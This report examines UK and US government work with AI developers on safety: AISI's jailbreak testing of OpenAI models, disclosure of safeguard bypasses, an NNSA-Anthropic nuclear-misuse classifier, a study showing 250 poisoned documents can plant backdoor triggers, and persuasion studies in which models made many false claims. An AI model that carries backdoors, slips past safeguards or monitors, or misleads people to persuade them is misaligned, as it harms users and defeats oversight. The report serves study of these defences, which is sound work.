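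Misuse may be harder to police in cybersecurity than in biology. Security staff look for weaknesses in software much as criminals do, so a filter that blocks everything suspicious would also block a lot of legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of those in cybersecurity.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, because at least some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests consist of prompts designed to defeat its older models. But in some of those tests, half the prompts were written by an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra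 did well on them.

AISI may have contributed to this change. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which probably include some of AISI's, and a year of repeated failures would give any company a reason to look for defenses beyond filters. But OpenAI mainly describes training the model against its own automated attackers, which it would have had good reason to do anyway once its models became capable of dangerous hacking. AISI's link to this change is much weaker than its link to the classifier repairs of 2025.

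### How a report becomes a repair

Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, developers need a routine way to handle reports of them. Software companies have had one for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company repairs it, and the researcher publishes the details after an agreed delay, traditionally a few months. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on checking reports, deciding which are most urgent and crediting the finder.

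On 2 September 2025, AISI and the centre published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting this system to AI safeguards. They considered two options, paying researchers who report ways around a safeguard or only giving them somewhere to report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that developers clearly define success, address known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce.

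They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a reporting programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe notes their advice that companies need mature security management first, because companies without it may mishandle the reports they receive.

Disclosure practices developed for conventional software don't fit AI safeguards perfectly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that attacks on AI exploit patterns a model has learned from data rather than instructions a programmer wrote. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and a repair that stops one wording of an attack may miss another. The same jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. AISI and the centre left open how companies should cooperate in such cases, and how to judge the severity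 of a bypass without knowing where someone will use the model.

OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT Agent is one example of how a company handles reported jailbreaks. Reports can come from its bounty programme, social media or its own monitoring of conversations. A response team tries to reproduce the jailbreak and confirms that the safeguards missed it. It then patches the automated systems, updates the company's policies and tests, and considers whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI carries out all these steps itself, including deciding how serious the problem is.

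Outside researchers object to this. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, together wrote the complaint mentioned earlier that developers contest severity and set their own timetables. They credit OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. But for biological and chemical weapons, those routes are open only to selected researchers, use unpublished grading criteria and require confidentiality agreements that can last indefinitely. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may not be free to warn the other companies.

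It can be hard to get an answer from other AI developers. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no established one.

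Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their findings in general terms once a flaw is repaired. They also propose an independent clearing house that would judge severity and alert every affected company at once. Gleave's organisation is paid to do the kind of testing he wants companies to take more seriously, so he could benefit from these changes, but he also has something to lose by criticising its clients.

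### Whether government testers fare better

OpenAI seems to give government testers more attention than non-government testers. It met AISI about once a week, put its engineers in direct contact with the testers and built custom configurations for them. It also patched all seven of AISI's early attacks on ChatGPT Agent. When FAR.AI reported several partial weaknesses in GPT-5, OpenAI said it was acting on "some" of them and would strengthen the system after release. AISI's attacks were more serious, which may explain part of the difference.

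Access to the system probably explains more. A tester who can see which layer failed can write a report that engineers can act on at once, while an outsider may have only a few screenshots of alarming output. The institutes' access to secret intelligence may also help, and developers can trust them not to publish attack instructions.

Political pressure may also matter. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that Anthropic opened a reporting channel for hacking jailbreaks, with no confidentiality agreement, after the US government forced its newest models off the market. Its programme for weapons jailbreaks remained closed. They conclude that outside pressure mattered more than the severity of the risk. AISI has no comparable power over an American company, yet OpenAI treated it well, so pressure can't be the whole explanation.

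OpenAI listened to the institutes more than before, but they did not control when it released its models. It published GPT-5's system card while it was still patching a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, and it released GPT-5.5 although AISI had not been able to check the final repairs. When it released GPT-5.6, it knew that AISI expected to break the model's safeguards again.

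## A nuclear weapons filter built with the US nuclear agency

A skilled private team might have found most of the flaws that AISI and CAISI reported to Anthropic and OpenAI, but much of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear weapons risks is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has that knowledge. It helped Anthropic turn some of it into a classifier that flags conversations with Claude that look like attempts to develop a nuclear weapon.

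### Why neither could do it alone

Power reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, so a student, an engineer and a weapons developer may ask similar questions. Someone who knows which details matter for a weapon can often tell them apart, but explaining how could reveal those details, so NNSA can't publish what makes a question dangerous. Anthropic had the conversations but couldn't pass them to a national security agency for expert judgement, because it had to protect its users' privacy.

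This difficulty may have discouraged other developers. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from a Vienna research centre on disarmament, notes that the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones. It suggests that people see little chance of progress without nuclear expertise and access to classified information.

NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024. Six months later President Biden asked the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year before the agency and Anthropic started work on a safeguard.

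### How the knowledge got into the filter

Anthropic described the method in August 2025. NNSA used its red-teaming findings to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it and build the classifier from it.

To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two repeated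 the process.

NNSA's knowledge therefore reached Anthropic as indicators and as feedback on individual examples. The indicators were general rules, presumably with the most sensitive content removed. The feedback conveyed knowledge less directly, because an expert can say that a classifier has misjudged a conversation without explaining why. Enough of these judgements can teach a classifier roughly which conversations to flag while the reasons stay secret.

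However, the test prompts were developed from examples provided by the same agency that wrote the indicators. A high score shows that the classifier learned NNSA's view of which conversations are dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle approaches the agency hadn't anticipated.

### What the test results mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. (The remaining 5.2% of harmful prompts were misses. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described them as false alarms and later corrected the story.)

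The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In real use, almost every conversation is harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than it did in the test.

Suppose that ten conversations in a million are dangerous. The classifier would catch 10 × 0.948, or about 9.5 of them on average. The number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the other 999,990 conversations:

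| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million | Dangerous conversations caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9.5 | 100% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent in most settings, more than 99 of every 100 flags here would be wrong. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

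The test was too small to show which row of the table is closest to the truth. If it had 300 prompts, about 80 were benign. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag none of 80 benign prompts about 45% of the time (0.99^80), and one with a 3.7% rate would flag none about 5% of the time. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.001%, Anthropic would need around 300,000 benign conversations without a false alarm.

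The table overstates the number of false alarms, because most people ask Claude about things like computer code or cooking, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, which makes them much harder to classify. Suppose only 1,000 of the million conversations concern anything nuclear, including the ten dangerous ones, and the classifier flags none of the others. A 1% false-alarm rate on the 990 harmless nuclear conversations would then produce about ten false alarms, and roughly half of all flags would be right. At 3.7% there would be about 37 false alarms, and one flag in five would be right. A human team could easily review that many flags.

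### Use on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running on a portion of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It monitored conversations for misuse, whereas the company's Constitutional Classifiers can block an answer.

The classifier soon raised false alarms when, during a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Such a filter is prone to this because a crisis can suddenly multiply the number of harmless conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic sent the flagged conversations to a second system, which summarises several of them together, and the extra context showed that they were harmless. A second stage like this can make a poor false-alarm rate manageable. If it cleared 99% of the 1,000 false alarms in the table's third row and kept all the real cases, reviewers would be left with ten false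 alarms and nine or ten dangerous conversations.

Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in real use, but gave little evidence for this. It published no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. Its one example of a successful catch involved its own red team, who were entering deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know that the classifier was running. This was a fair test of whether the system was working, but it doesn't show that the classifier can catch someone who is trying to hide their purpose. Anthropic also acknowledged that the artificial test conversations had been clearer than real ones.

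The classifier is still one of the better examples of a government changing a commercial product, though nobody has shown publicly how much safer NNSA's contribution made Claude. Anthropic was already building filters against other weapons, so it might have built a nuclear one without help, using public sources and retired weapons scientists. But NNSA's contribution would have been hard to replace, because Anthropic would have had no other good way to check that the filter correctly told dangerous content from harmless content.

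### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, as "a blueprint that any AI developer can use". The forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

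The forum already had a suitable channel, an agreement all its members had signed in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying new abilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). About a year later, the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling risky questions about hacking and biology. The update lists nuclear threats among the subjects members may share information about, but it doesn't mention Anthropic's classifier or any company that had adopted it.

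*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's main public work on the subject, links to Anthropic's account of the classifier only as an example of one possible safeguard, "classifiers to flag keywords". It doesn't recommend the method or discuss how well it works.

Other members may have adopted the method privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications about AI and nuclear threats could be dangerous, and promises to release material only after experts have reviewed it. A company might also keep a filter quiet so that people don't try to evade it. But the forum's public work shows no sign that the method had spread by early 2026.

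Other developers would probably also need their own arrangements with NNSA to copy the filter, because Anthropic's plan was for them to build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". The agency would then have to find staff to judge each company's test results.

The forum seems to favour an approach that relies less on secret information. At workshops it held with VCDNP in 2025, experts suggested concentrating on the security of nuclear sites and materials, partly because outsiders can study this without knowing how weapons work. One of the forum's aims is now to design tests that use no classified information. Six companies could share such tests much more easily, but the tests could miss dangers that only a weapons laboratory would recognise.

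### The partnership after 2025

In a post on the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, Anthropic later listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. This may mean only that the classifier had been built, since the company also hoped to expand its arrangements with the department.

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The following week, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump,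 Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The outcome of that review is unclear. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it more often applies to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. Anthropic lost a legal fight over the label in September, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). That ruling concerned the Pentagon and doesn't establish what happened at NNSA. The president's order didn't end all government testing of Claude. CAISI was checking Anthropic's safeguards again in June.

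Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but updating it would be harder. New models may be able to explain things that older ones couldn't, and the company would have nobody with NNSA's knowledge to check its changes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting its own analysts to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts could take over some of this work, but they wouldn't have an agency's access to current secrets.

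### Is there anything to filter?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the filter does much. She has a background in nuclear safety, and the institute is often critical of the AI industry. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) examines Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon. The AI Now Institute's summary of Khlaaf's criticism, also titled *Anthropic Has a Plan*, reports that she considers the promise "both a magic trick and security theater". A language model learns from its training data, so Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal if that data contained none.

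This is a serious objection, and NNSA's findings could have resolved it. The filter had an obvious purpose if a year of red-teaming showed that Claude gave dangerous help, but it was mostly a precaution if the tests showed that Claude had no useful knowledge. Anthropic doesn't say in its account which of these NNSA found.

But a model could be dangerous without being trained on secret information. It might combine scattered public facts, correct a user's mistakes or work out a missing step, and models have become much better at scientific reasoning since 2025. The filter could also be useful even if Claude's answers wouldn't help build a weapon, because someone who repeatedly asks for help with one may be worth investigating.

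The forum's experts thought the main obstacle for a would-be attacker was getting suitable nuclear material, so guarding that material might do more good than restricting what a model can explain. This argument is persuasive for a small terrorist group, but less so for a government that already has nuclear facilities and wants a weapon. That case is relevant because Anthropic's work with NNSA began as an assessment of how Claude might help nuclear weapons spread.

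### Secrecy and private power

Outsiders can't check the filter because the indicators and test conversations aren't public, though keeping them secret is reasonable, as it is for reports of jailbreaks. NNSA gave Anthropic a check from outside the company, but the agency had helped to build what it was checking. There are also no public figures from real use. Anthropic could publish how many conversations the filter flags and how many of those flags are wrong without telling an attacker anything useful. Cleared experts from a third organisation could examine the indicators and test conversations.

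The arrangement also gave a private company part of the government's understanding of what makes nuclear questions dangerous. NNSA limited the risk by choosing what to include in the indicators and withholding the underlying secrets. But the classifier now contains some of that understanding. Someone who stole a copy could test thousands of questions on it and learn which subjects worry the agency, so Anthropic has to protect it as carefully as the list of indicators.

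This concern became more concrete in 2026. Within seven months of the announcement, the government had gone from praising Anthropic as a partner to treating it as a security risk. Even if the government ends a contract, it can't easily take back what the company has learned.

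## Joint studies with universities and grants to them

AISI's work with universities is much more open than the work behind Anthropic's nuclear filter, which relies on knowledge few academics will ever see. AISI and universities have jointly published studies of how attackers could corrupt a model's training and how models change people's political views. AISI also leads a £27 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

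### Hidden behaviour from 250 documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. In an attack called data poisoning, someone could publish documents that train a model to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Developers can miss a backdoor in ordinary tests because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

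In October 2025, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported that earlier studies were wrong to assume an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. If that assumption were true, large models would be safer, because they train on much more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever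 the trigger appeared. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked reliably with 250, regardless of model size. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

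Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also planted a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the trigger was present, both models complied with requests they would otherwise have refused. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

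The study is still far from showing that someone could sabotage a commercial model. A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions, might need many more documents. The team didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive a developer's later safety training, and extra training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

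Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data, but argued that publishing the finding would help defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to commit to a set of documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. They suggested filtering data before training and searching for backdoors afterwards.

The finding gives developers a good reason to change how they screen data, because a check that looks for large amounts of suspicious material could easily miss 250 documents among more than 100 million. However, no developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its screening because of the study. Companies disclose little about how they filter training data, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

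If any developer changed how it builds models because of this study, it was most likely Anthropic, which didn't have to wait for a government report. Javier Rando, who worked at Anthropic and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, designed and ran the largest experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. But the idea seems to have come mainly from researchers at public institutions. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI and Oxford ran the earlier experiments that led to the central hypothesis, and AISI's Robert Kirk led the writing. Anthropic could have done this research alone, but it might not have thought of the question so soon.

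### What makes a model persuasive

AISI studied political persuasion with researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* and had no authors from AI companies. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss politics with one of 19 models.

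Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The difference apparently came from post-training, the further training a developer does after a model has learned from a large body of general text.

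The researchers also post-trained models themselves, in two ways, to make them more persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. Training a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind worked better. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added an average of 2.3 points to the effect of two open-weight Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

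Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry about political advertising, added less than half a point.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations, and many of those claims were false. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But the newer GPT-4o was only 62% accurate when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, the newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. Choosing replies for their persuasiveness also reduced the Llama models' accuracy, but only by about two points.

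When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. A developer may therefore be able to correct the inaccuracy without making the model less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave developers a practical reason to check both persuasiveness and accuracy whenever they change a model's post-training. It is unclear whether any developer now does so because of the study. The results for the small Llama model also show that developers' control is limited, because someone who wants a persuasive model can train an open-weight one without any company's permission.

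### AI against champion debaters

The 2025 study suggested that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce relevant information almost instantly. AISI and Oxford tested this with colleagues from Stanford and the London School of Economics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations.

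They gave the human experts a fair chance. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still won by a clear margin against every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
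| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The researchers compared each attempt only with the AI conversations from the same experiment. The debaters matched the AI only when it was made to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, it wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

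AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by less than 7p.

However, most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics for long, though regular conversations with a chatbot might have more influence. Participants were also paid,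 and many people would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about government policy.

The second study strengthens the case for developers to work on accuracy. When more of their partner's claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to think it had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that accuracy would depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences. A developer could also weaken a model's advantage by limiting the length and speed of its answers, but that would probably annoy most users.

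### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays outside researchers to work on questions it considers important. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment) and on controlling systems that don't.

AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. The first partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others joined. This brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

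AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and funded 60 projects. According to the British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), these projects are in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the whole fund went to the 60 projects.

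AISI judged first-stage applications on whether they were relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor from AISI. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria, according to AISI's *How to apply*.

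Successful applicants can receive computing time as well as money. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) mentions a "substantial compute budget" with Amazon and other providers, and dedicated hardware for projects that need extra security. Start-ups can apply too, but instead of a grant they may receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the company.

The projects extend beyond computer science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to controlling AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

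Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. There is no sign that he influenced the award to LawZero, and the published procedure leaves the assessment to reviewers and a separate panel. But AISI's announcement doesn't mention the overlap, and AISI could easily explain how it handled this.

It is too early to say whether the grants have improved any commercial model. AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, so many of them will run into 2027. Its public pages on the project describe the awards but no findings. When results appear, AISI could compare the 60 funded projects with the 41 finalists that received nothing. If most of the unsuccessful teams did their proposed research with other money, the grants will have made less difference than they seem to.

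In February, AISI and the government both said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It doesn't give a reason.

### Smaller grants, and Canada's share

Before the Alignment Project, AISI started the Systemic Safety Grants in 2024 to support research on the risks of using AI in places such as hospitals, banks and power grids. It ran the scheme with two parts of UKRI: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports business. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a University of Cambridge research centre, advertised seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months. Applicants had to be in the UK but could work with foreign partners, according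 to DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, an announcement from AISI's parent department. AISI chose 20 projects.

The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. It covers subjects such as misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems, according to Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. In *Grants*, AISI asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A public funder is right to ask for this, but applicants have an incentive to say their research qualifies.

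The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and has used it to fund four Canadian teams as part of Britain's Alignment Project. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each project will receive up to $165,000 a year. At that rate, the $1 million would support all four for about 18 months. Amii (2026), an Alberta research institute, says that two of the projects, by its fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure.

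This arrangement lets a country with a smaller budget use AISI's selection process and pay only for its own researchers. But the Canadian programme therefore depends partly on Britain's choice of subjects, and may need a new partner if AISI doesn't run another round.

### Who owns the results

Researchers own what they produce with an Alignment Project grant from the British government, but they give the government a permanent, free licence to use, publish and sell it in support of other projects. The licence is in the standard contract from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Other funders in the coalition can set different terms.

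The contract's standard terms don't oblige researchers to publish. Researchers can claim publishing costs as an expense, and they must send AISI a final report, which need not be public. AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the project and the funder. Projects with venture capital might face extra limits to protect commercial information.

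Some flexibility about publication makes sense for research on defeating safeguards. But it also lets a funder and a researcher agree to keep an embarrassing result private without anyone else knowing. A better rule would require publication by default, with a short public notice whenever a project withholds something for security reasons.

The contract also gives the government considerable power over the research. DSIT can change a project's scope with reasonable notice, or end the grant with 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. Recipients must tell the department about money from other sources and can't accept it without approval. These terms may be meant to protect taxpayers' money, but they would also allow a minister to drop a project that had become politically awkward. Government funding, like company funding, could therefore threaten the researchers' independence.

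### What academics still can't study

Grants can pay for staff, computing time and access to commercial models, but they can't make a company reveal how it built a model or let outsiders study one before its release. AISI's descriptions of the Alignment Project list cloud computing and credits for using models online, but not access to unreleased models. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, doesn't provide that access either.

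The persuasion researchers found that the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than the older one, but they couldn't find out why because OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed. They also had to use outside estimates of how much computing had gone into the largest models. Souly and her colleagues used Pythia in some of their poisoning experiments because its creators had published its code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Developers of leading commercial models rarely release anything similar.

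A university team that finds a flaw after a model's release may prompt a repair or influence the next model, but it is too late to affect the decision to release. AISI can sometimes report a flaw earlier, while the developer is still working on the model, as it did with GPT-5.

Some academics work for both AISI and a university. Kobi Hackenburg, Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield had posts at both AISI and Oxford when they worked on the 2026 persuasion study. Joint posts are probably one of the better ways to move knowledge between government and universities, but they help only a few people, who presumably can't share a company's confidential information with their university colleagues.

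In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that companies and academics should do different kinds of research. It says that work needing frontier models and large amounts of computing is often difficult for independent researchers, and encourages them to concentrate on theory and on ideas that may not fit any company's plans.

This division of work is partly justified. Bergemann and Morris don't need an unreleased model to study incentives, and a theory may remain useful long after today's models are obsolete. But the division is also convenient for OpenAI, because it leaves the testing of its newest models to its own staff and the outsiders it selects. Academics could test many more of their ideas if developers gave vetted teams supervised access before release. Alternatively, AISI could run an academic's experiment on an unreleased model and publish only the general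 result, though it would need the developer's consent and enough staff.

### Should AISI be a funder?

Supporters of public funding can point to how little money alignment research received before. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy also funds Transformer, a news site about AI.) The Alignment Project's first £15 million was about $20 million. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued at the launch that alignment was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself.

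Companies also have little reason to pay for some of this research, because a general method for making AI safer may take years to develop and may help their rivals as much as it helps them. The 800 applications suggest that many researchers were willing to do such work if someone funded it, although some presumably had other sources of money.

In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) advised AISI, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, to concentrate on work that others can't do and to avoid "becoming a research funder". They worry that AISI's technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset, could easily have too much to do.

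The Alignment Project shows how supporting grants could strain AISI's staff. AISI promised each of the 101 shortlisted applicants four weeks of help from a research sponsor. Funded projects typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, so 60 projects could mean 60 calls a month, in addition to reading reports and advising on problems. AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff, and it may need the same people to test a new model at short notice.

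But much of a grant's value may come from AISI's expertise. Its staff know which safeguards have failed and which methods developers might use, knowledge that an ordinary research council would struggle to match. Sponsors can also learn from the researchers they advise, so the time they spend advising may also help AISI's own work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't object to public funding in general. They want AISI to develop research plans on difficult subjects with ARIA, which funds ambitious, high-risk research. AISI could go further by letting ARIA or UKRI handle applications, contracts and payments while its scientists help choose the questions and review the best proposals. The Systemic Safety Grants already involved UKRI in this way. This seems better than ending AISI's role, because the grants would still benefit from its advice while taking up less of its staff's time.

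### Taking money from the companies

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute, but AISI's announcement doesn't give their shares. All four companies have a commercial interest in how people judge the safety of AI, so their involvement could compromise the research they help to fund.

The main danger is probably that a company will favour research that helps its products over research that might embarrass it, rather than interfere openly. This could happen if each funder can score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI says that its grant doesn't influence the selection process, which is plausible for the first round because its money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. Anthropic and Amazon were partners before applications opened, so the same argument doesn't apply to them, but there is no evidence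 that either company favoured research in this way.

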